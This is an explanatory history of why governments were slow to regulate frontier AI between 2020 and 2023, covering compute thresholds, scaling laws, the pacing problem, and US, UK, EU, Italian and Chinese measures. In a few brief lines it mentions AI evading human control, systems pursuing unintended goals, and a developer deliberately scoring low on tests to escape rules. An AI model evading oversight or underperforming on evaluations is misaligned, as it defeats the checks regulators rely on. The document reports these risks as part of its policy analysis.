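# Why governments were slow to respond to frontier AI, 2020 to 2025

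## Frontier AI, policy attention and the idea of a regulatory lag

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Between 2020 and 2025, a small number of companies improved these models every few months. Governments mostly funded AI research, promoted the industry and helped to build its infrastructure, but adopted few laws regulating the models themselves. The main exceptions were China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a 2023 US executive order, the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and later statutes in California and New York. Critics call the delay between the technology and the law a regulatory lag. Scientists and lawyers made the same complaint about nanotechnology and genetic testing in the 2000s.

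### How developers make a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The definition excludes specialised programs, even a drug-discovery program that can propose toxic molecules, because narrower rules suit them better. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, conceded that its wording was too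 imprecise for a statute. EU law uses a wider class, the general-purpose AI model, which covers any model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Frontier models are the most advanced members of that class.

Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which connect layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the network, typically having it predict the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised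 chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Finally, they add the chat window, filters and web access that turn the model into a product.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers execute during training. With more compute, a developer can train a larger network on more data, and the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls fairly regularly. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, so a company with a working training method can raise capability by spending more on the same method. Task performance improves less regularly than loss, however. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that some abilities appear in apparent jumps and that performance on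 a few tasks has worsened as models grew.

Companies acted on the regularity by increasing training compute. Heim and Koessler put its growth at about fourfold a year since 2010, and Bengio and colleagues put it at about fivefold a year for the largest models. Bengio and colleagues also report that since early 2025 a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. This change matters for the laws described next.

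### Why laws count operations

A legislator who wants to bind only the most capable models needs a test that a company can apply before it has finished building one. A developer can't measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can estimate the training compute from the planned design and the amount of data. This is the main reason compute thresholds entered the law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26.

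By Heim and Koessler's calculation, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed executes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about a year to reach the American threshold of 10^26. In practice they would take somewhat longer, since chips rarely run at full speed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of such runs at roughly $7 million and $70 million. If compute quadruples every year, the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounts to about 20 months of progress.

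Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, favour compute thresholds for several further reasons. The amount of compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A developer can escape a rule based on a particular test by deliberately scoring low, but cutting compute weakens the model unless the developer also has better methods. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares start-ups and universities. Regulators use similarly crude first filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

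Compute is only an indirect measure of risk. It correlates loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats compute as a "very imperfect proxy" that can trigger closer scrutiny but should not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Heim and Koessler agree. They would use the threshold to decide which companies must notify the state and test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards should follow. Sara Hooker, a listed contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, went further in 2024 and argued that the link between compute and risk was too unstable for such thresholds, which might soon be obsolete.

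Events since then have strengthened part of her case. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU, US and British approaches and found that none attached any duty to the compute a model uses while answering. Yet a developer can compensate for a smaller training run by letting the model reason longer or try a problem many times. Ansari gives the example of a capability that might need 10^26 training operations in one design and only 10^24 in another. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, so the models just below the threshold keep getting more capable. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more firms cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore have reasons both to lower it and to raise it. As of September 2026, the European threshold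 remained in force, while the American one had ended when the order was revoked.

### Noticing, promoting and binding

A threshold is useful only to a government that has decided to impose duties, and most of what governments did about AI in these years imposed none. Policy attention is the time, text and staff that a government gives a subject, whether or not a rule follows. Examples include parliamentary hearings, national strategies and new offices that study AI models. Promotional policy is public action meant to speed up AI through research money, subsidies, tax relief, faster permits or deliberately light regulation. A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by a penalty or an order. Guidance does not qualify, nor does a company's public promise to a minister, however detailed.

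The distinction matters because a count of government activity mixes all of these together. A state can publish a great deal about AI and spend billions on it without placing any new legal duty on the developers of frontier models. A government may also withhold a rule to attract investment, which is a policy choice, and recording it simply as slowness would be misleading.

The European Union regulated AI earlier than most governments, but in 2021 it was active on AI without having proposed a rule for frontier models. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that the European Commission was monitoring developments across the member states, leading talks on ethics with other countries, and investing billions of euros through its research and recovery programmes. The Commission also proposed a law in 2021, but it covered AI systems designed for specific purposes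 and did not define general-purpose AI. A model that could write software, summarise a contract and answer medical questions therefore had no obvious place in it. Negotiators were still contesting rules for frontier models in December 2023.

### The pacing problem

Emborg's title refers to the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), gave it a popular form. The book's basic law, which a fellow blogger quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011), reads: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Downes expected conflicts to multiply as the gap grew. Legal systems change slowly by design. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008) points out that judges apply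 old precedents to new facts, and that legislatures deliberate at length to restrain passion and overreaction. That design works well as long as society and technology also change in small steps.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant made a stronger claim in 2011. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he argued that the law was slower than technology and, if anything, getting slower, because of gridlock in legislatures, rigid rulemaking procedures in agencies and long delays in court. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight. American food law is an example of outdated rules. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later research suggested that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause some cancer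 in animals at very high doses. Congress changed the provision in 1996.

Applied to AI, the pacing problem predicts that the first binding rules will fit an earlier generation of models, that new kinds of system will go without rules for a while, and that the gap will widen unless lawmakers change their procedures. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs use 64 times as much compute at the end of a three-year legislative process as at its start. But compute is an input, so the harms a law is meant to prevent need not have grown 64-fold, and a well-drafted duty, such as testing a model before release, may still make sense for a bigger model. The prediction is stronger for rules that name a particular technique or number than for rules that set a general obligation.

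### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

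People often cite the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma together, but they explain slow regulation differently. If the pacing problem is the right diagnosis, a faster legislature is a remedy. Collingridge's argument implies that speed alone would not help, because legislators would still not know what to forbid. On his account, governments will hesitate over AI while models have few users and little documented harm, and when evidence arrives they will face businesses, workers and investors who depend on the technology. Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' choice between acting early and waiting for evidence the "evidence dilemma".

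AI may also leave less time between the two stages than older technologies did. According to Emborg, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. Some decisions become irreversible almost immediately. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He recommended choices that remain easy to reverse, several technical options instead of one, and systems made of many small units instead of a few very large ones with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits the last recommendation poorly. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and companies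 have committed hundreds of billions to data centres for the next ones.

### What "slow" is measured against

Neither idea specifies how fast a government ought to act. Writers on AI policy often call governments slow without stating what they are comparing them with. The most common comparison is with the pace of the technology itself, which is also the harshest standard. When models improve every few months, any legislature that holds hearings and consults the public will look slow, even if it is working unusually fast by its own standards.

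The response to frontier AI can look less slow when judged against other industries. Congress took 38 years to revise its rule on food additives. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct in the software market about six years after it occurred, which the judges noted was a long time in computing. Against these examples, a few years between a new kind of AI model and the first law on it might seem ordinary or even quick, but the comparison is fair only if the older technology spread at a similar speed and put as much at risk.

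The third yardstick is the harm that a rule is supposed to prevent. A law is late if the damage happens first or becomes irreversible while lawmakers deliberate. A law can also come too early. Fairfield, in a book on law and technology, sets out the case that law can keep up and is often far ahead. On this view, lawyers and judges may wait years for a technology to mature because a premature rule would be a mistake. The same passage includes a warning that the disconnect between law and technology will keep growing unless the overhaul of law begins now. This yardstick comes closest to what people want to know when they ask whether a government acted in time, but it is the hardest to apply to frontier AI because it requires estimating harms that may not have happened yet.

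## 2020 to November 2022: governments fund AI while language models grow

The technology behind ChatGPT was public long before OpenAI released the product on 30 November 2022. In January 2020 researchers showed that language models, neural networks that predict text, improve predictably as they grow. Within about two years companies had built models several hundred times larger than any in that study. Over the same period the American and British governments wrote AI strategies, set up offices and funded research and chip factories, but imposed almost no binding rules on the companies that trained the models.

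| Date | Language models | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Researchers publish scaling laws | |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | |
| November 2020 | | US budget office issues memo M-21-06 |
| January 2021 | | US National AI Initiative Act becomes law |
| March 2021 | | US National Security Commission on AI issues its final report |
| September 2021 | | UK publishes its National AI Strategy |
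| December 2021 | DeepMind describes Gopher (280 billion) | |
| April 2022 | Google describes PaLM (540 billion) | |
| August 2022 | | US CHIPS and Science Act becomes law |
| October 2022 | | US publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and restricts chip exports to China |

### From the scaling laws to PaLM

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. They found that a model's loss fell along a power law as they increased its size, data or training compute. When compute is the limiting factor and the developer divides it well between size and data, the loss L varies with compute C as L ∝ C^(−0.05). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Their fit also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model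 about five times larger.

Each step brought a small gain, but the pattern held across more than six orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it weakening at the upper end and expected larger models to perform better, though they noted that the trend must eventually flatten. A policymaker would have found little to react to in the paper, since it described no product or accident and measured loss rather than practical abilities.

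OpenAI tested the expectation four months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Until then, developers had usually pre-trained a general model and then adjusted its weights for each new task with thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 also allowed few-shot learning, in which a user typed an instruction, a few worked examples (typically 10 to 100) and a new case, and the model continued the pattern with its weights unchanged. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which was over 100 times smaller.

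With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem in the test and 80 percent of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only half of the two-digit sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so memorisation explains little of the score. GPT-3 correctly answered 65 percent of analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, on which applicants averaged 57 percent. It could not spell words backwards, and it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

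Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people in the United States to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. Participants were right 52 percent of the time about GPT-3's articles, when guessing would have given 50 percent, and 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model. The paper also had a section on misuse, so by May 2020 governments had a written warning from GPT-3's developer.

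Larger models followed, and their makers described them openly. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, a theoretical study from October 2022, cites papers on Google's LaMDA and PaLM, Meta's OPT, and Gopher, which came from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. It also cites DeepMind's March 2022 paper on Chinchilla, which revised the earlier advice on model size. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but DeepMind trained it on far more text with the same compute. It outperformed Gopher, and parameter counts were a poor guide to ability from then on.

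None of these models would have reached the compute thresholds that governments later adopted. Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training text, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM. The EU's strictest category, for models presumed to pose systemic risk, starts at 10^25.

### The American instruction not to hamper AI

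On 17 November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued memo M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. His office oversees federal agencies' spending and rules. He wrote that agencies must avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He also told them to reject any precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard, and to consider not regulating where the country did not need a uniform national standard. In some circumstances, they could use their powers against burdensome or inconsistent state laws.

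The memo still allowed an agency to propose a rule if it identified a specific problem, weighed costs against benefits, and compared the AI system with whatever it would replace. A diagnostic program that made some mistakes, but fewer than doctors, would presumably pass this test. Before writing a rule, however, agencies were to consider guidance, pilot schemes with exemptions from existing regulations, and voluntary industry standards. The memo set only one deadline and provided no money. By 17 May 2021, agencies had to submit plans listing their legal powers over AI, the regulatory barriers that companies had reported, and any rules they were considering.

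Vought accepted that AI would change quickly. He expected this to make detailed technical rules impractical, so he advised against them. In an appendix, he warned that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways people had not intended. But neither the guidance nor its technical appendix mentions language models. Vought confined the guidance to "narrow" AI, which he described as learning "domain-specific or specialized tasks". That description fits a program that reads X-rays or scores loan applications, but not GPT-3, whose users chose the task each time they typed a prompt.

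*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, from the policy institute Brookings, called the memo reasoned and its scope reasonable, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

### Research money and chip factories

Congress was more willing to fund AI than to regulate its developers. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws, lists the Act as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector (*National AI Initiative Act*, 2021). The Act required the president to run an AI initiative for ten years, with a coordinating office in the White House, a committee of federal agencies to write a strategic plan, and a committee of outside advisers. It also commissioned a study of AI's effects on the workforce.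 The defence bill also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support the development of AI standards, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance* (2021).

DLT's *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2021), a blog post from a company that sells technology to public agencies, puts the Act's funding at nearly $6.5 billion over five years. Most of it was to go to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research. GovForum's *NDAA FY21 "National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020" Industry and Funding* gives the figures in the House version of the bill as $868 million for the foundation, $200 million for the Department of Energy, $64 million for NIST and some smaller amounts. If these are annual figures, they come to about $5.8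 billion over five years, roughly consistent with DLT's total. However, the Act only authorised the spending. Congress supplies the money in separate appropriations, usually year by year, so DLT overstates the Act's effect by saying that it "provides" the full sum.

The provisions that set up the office and the committees do not mention language models. The closest reference is in the outside advisers' list of topics, which includes "progress toward artificial general intelligence", usually meaning a machine with broad human-level ability. The advisers also had to form a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose first topic was bias, including the authorities' use of facial recognition.

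The National Security Commission on AI, an independent body created by Congress, was led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes the warning in the commission's March 2021 final report: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission urged Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. By comparison, DLT's total for the National AI Initiative Act averages about $1.3 billion a year. The commission was cautious about regulation and suggested that lawmakers consider making existing rules more flexible. It could only make recommendations, so its report did not bind companies or release any money.

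The largest sum in this period went to chip manufacturing. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidise factories. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chipmaking. Companies that accepted subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. Its science provisions authorised further research spending and named AI among the fields the National Science Foundation should prioritise. The Act gave developers of language models no new duties, although they depended on advanced chips more than almost any other industry.

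Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that public programmes of this kind disprove the idea that law lags behind technology. Their 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, *How the State Built This AI Moment*, compares AI to a horse that governments bred and trained and now describe as a runaway. They point out that governments had been publishing AI strategies since at least 2017, mostly to move research into commercial use, and that Britain offered tax breaks to AI and robotics companies. These policies are good evidence that officials were paying attention to AI and wanted it to spread.

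Doezema and Frahm also claim that ChatGPT is a product of those policies, but this claim has less support. Private companies financed GPT-3 and its main successors, and Doezema and Frahm trace no public grant to any of these models. Governments could also have promoted AI early and still regulated it late.

### The British strategy of 2021

DeepMind was based in London, and Britain had discussed the dangers of advanced AI earlier than most countries. Ritchie and colleagues report that a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed immediately. After Brexit, his government saw lighter technology regulation as an economic advantage over the EU.

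The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". It kept the policy of having each sector's existing regulators oversee how AI was used there. Ministers admitted that this could produce overlapping or contradictory rules. They promised a white paper on whether to add rules across all sectors, and said they would consider removing some existing ones. The strategy launched work on technical standards and reported more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, but it created no new duties for developers.

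According to Ritchie and colleagues, the strategy's regulatory concerns were mainly bias, a lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. Their list does not include language models. Near the end, however, the strategy proposed future work on catastrophic risks, so the government had acknowledged them in principle more than a year before ChatGPT. A follow-up paper in July 2022 asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". This made early action on language models hard to justify, because most of the dangers researchers attributed to them were still hypothetical.

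### Facial recognition, biased decisions and privacy

Lawmakers did act where AI was already affecting people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to that of a shoplifter. In 2019 San Francisco had banned its agencies from using the technology, and other cities followed. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. Since 2019 California had required some automated accounts to identify themselves as bots. According to Ritchie and colleagues, deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos of real people) were another widespread concern, particularly sexual ones.

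The federal government gathered many of these concerns in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on 4 October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people's data.
- People should know when a system is in use and why it reached a result.
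- People should be able to turn to a human instead.

A technical companion suggests ways for organisations to put the principles into practice, such as continuous checks for discrimination. Neither document has legal force.

The Blueprint covers automated systems that could significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Its principles are easy to apply to an algorithm that rejects loan applications. They are harder to apply to a model that writes whatever a user requests, since such a model may make no decision about anyone. A hiring tool built on GPT-3 would fall within the Blueprint's scope, but the principles offered much less guidance on what OpenAI should have done before releasing the model.

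These priorities were reasonable given the evidence at the time. Facial recognition had already harmed identifiable people, and courts and civil rights agencies knew how to handle discrimination. The evidence of harm from GPT-3 consisted mostly of experiments and warnings. Language models were still at the first stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easier to control but its effects are hard to predict.

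### How rules about uses missed general-purpose models

American guidance, British strategy and the first draft of the EU's AI Act all tied regulation mainly to what people used AI for. Under this approach, regulators start with an activity such as hiring, lending, policing or medical diagnosis and ask what could go wrong when AI is involved. This has advantages, because the same software can be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital, and a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would. Use-based rules also do not need to be rewritten when a different kind of software takes over the same job.

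The approach works less well for a model with no particular purpose. Suppose a developer trains one model and rents it to a hospital, a recruitment firm and an advertising agency. The hospital and the recruiter must follow the rules of their own sectors, but the developer works in none of those sectors and may have no duty to test the model. If the training data has made the model biased, each customer has to discover the problem separately, even though only the developer can examine the data and retrain the model. Doezema and Frahm similarly criticize the draft AI Act for placing responsibility mainly on those who used AI.

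Some dangerous uses also fall outside every regulated sector. Producing fake news articles, the ability that Brown and colleagues measured, requires no licence and involves no decision about a customer. The same is true of producing instructions for a cyberattack. After the harm had occurred, a regulator could prosecute the person who misused the model if an existing law covered the act. A rule about the model could instead require its developer to look for such abilities before release.

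### Official responses to GPT-3

None of the measures described so far set a rule for GPT-3 or similar models. But these are only the main American and British measures. They leave out parliamentary hearings, defence and intelligence work, and most other countries, so official bodies may have reacted to GPT-3 in ways not covered here.

*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points in the same direction with a broader count. Its database of AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 shows an average of 0.15 a month before ChatGPT, or roughly two a year, and one a month afterwards. The post describes government responses to new AI capabilities before the generative era as "minimal or nonexistent", and its author knows of no government response to the image-recognition program AlexNet or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The only notable response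 it records came from a company, OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. One person coded the events by hand and claims only to know of no others, so the database could easily be missing smaller official responses.

Within months of GPT-3's release, researchers were discussing what it meant for society. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come only from a larger model and more data. Several expected much larger models to keep improving. Participants also discussed the need to test such models continuously for bias, misuse and safety problems, which they called red-teaming. The report was public by February 2021, a month after the National AI Initiative Act became law.

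### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, three days after the Blueprint appeared, the US Commerce Department published a binding rule on the hardware behind frontier AI. Companies needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, which the department would normally refuse. The rule also restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without permission. Its main provisions were in force by 21 October. The department invited public comments only after issuing the rule.

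The US government could move this fast without a new statute because Congress had already given it broad power over exports that affect national security. In the preceding years, it had used export restrictions against Chinese technology companies, most notably Huawei. The National Security Commission on AI had also discussed controls on technology with military uses. By contrast, no federal agency had a comparable power to license the training of language models inside the United States.

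Under the rule, Chinese laboratories needed the US government's permission to buy chips such as Nvidia's A100, the chip used in Heim and Koessler's calculation. The rule did not restrict American companies, which could still buy ten thousand A100s and train a model without telling the government.

Even this rule soon ran into the pacing problem. It applied to chips that had high computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023.

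## November 2022 to October 2023: the first responses after ChatGPT

OpenAI later told the civil court in Rome that it had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, to collect feedback from a varied group of users, and had not expected its popularity (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Governments in Europe, China and the United States responded within eleven months. Where they imposed legal duties, they relied on laws that predated ChatGPT.

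| Date | Days after launch | Response | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | 120 | Italy's privacy authority restricts ChatGPT | EU data protection law |
| 11 April 2023 | 132 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | Existing laws on cybersecurity and data |
| 16 May 2023 | 167 | US Senate hearing on AI oversight | None used |
| 21 July 2023 | 233 | Seven companies make promises to the White House | None used |
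| 15 August 2023 | 258 | China's rules take effect | Existing laws on cybersecurity and data |
| 30 October 2023 | 334 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Mainly the Defense Production Act |

### A model that legislators could try

ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3. Outside developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, but they had needed some skill to get good results. ChatGPT required only a free account and a question. A legislator could see in a few minutes that it wrote fluent letters and summaries but also invented facts. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, had ChatGPT write a resolution urging Congress to examine AI, and he introduced it on 26 January 2023.

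OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It reported that the model passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers, up from around the bottom 10 percent for the previous model. A later reanalysis put GPT-4's rank considerably lower, but the improvement was still large. OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published most of these details for GPT-3, so officials had less public information about the newer model.

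OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Anyone who tried ChatGPT that December to find out what AI could do was using a weaker model than OpenAI's best.

### Two public warnings

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Dated 22 March, a week after GPT-4's release, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable models and large computing clusters, independent audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

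The early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI helped create a popular image generator (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The institute later counted more than 31,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of these companies announced a pause.

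The request would have been hard to enforce. Kahn pointed out that the signatories did not define how to measure a model's power or how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request covered models larger than GPT-4 and that the institute did not want to stop other AI research or withdraw existing products. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so other laboratories could not know whether their own models were larger.

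Critics also disagreed with the letter's aims. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thought a moratorium would hold back useful work in health care, education and food, and would set a bad precedent for governments regulating technology they did not understand. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter exaggerated the power of AI and distracted from harms already happening, such as discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies. A minister seeking advice in March 2023 would have found experts divided over which danger was urgent.

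The second warning avoided most of these disputes by proposing nothing specific. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as professors from Chinese universities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

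The people building the models had endorsed the warning, which made it difficult to dismiss extinction as a worry of outsiders. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. Endorsing the one-sentence warning also required little of the companies, because it did not commit them or any government to a particular action.

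### Italy restricts ChatGPT

The first binding response came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed users' personal data and chats. Ten days later the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. He acted alone, and the other board members ratified the decision on 8 April.

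The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, based its order against OpenAI on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training its algorithms on it. The Garante also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

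The two sides settled the immediate dispute within a month. They met by videoconference on 5 April, and on 11 April the authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use and have false information about themselves corrected or erased, and ask users their age. It had longer to plan stronger age checks and run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023).

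Some of these conditions concerned how OpenAI trained its models, which few other governments had addressed, but they covered only the personal data used in training. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to test whether GPT-4 could help with a cyberattack, and it had no mandate to do so.

The Garante's emergency power had changed OpenAI's behaviour within weeks, but its ordinary procedure took 19 months and ended in a €15 million fine in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The judge reasoned that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish authority, because OpenAI had gained a recognised base in Ireland in February 2024, while the case was still open. The ruling therefore concerned jurisdiction, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as overturning the substance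 of the decision.

### China regulates chatbots as a source of content

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The public had until 10 May to comment, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Seven government bodies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the full text in English.

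The regulators could move this quickly partly because they did not need a new statute. They based the measures on existing laws covering cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. They also reused two recent regulations:

- Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had been obliged to assess their security and file details with the regulator. Article 17 of the new measures extends these duties to generative AI services of the same kind.
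- In November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, regulators had issued rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023. Article 12 applies their labelling requirements to generated images and video.

Most of the new duties concern a chatbot's output and the data it uses. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. They must also take steps against discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and protect personal information. When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can demand details of the training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

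A technical standard published in February 2024 set out how companies were to carry out the security assessment. A provider had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw a sample of 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The provider also had to test the model on questions it should refuse, such as some political ones, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. Most of the 31 risks the standard listed fell under prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of individual rights. Zou and Zhang similarly conclude that the 2023 measures deal particularly with the safety and security of information content.

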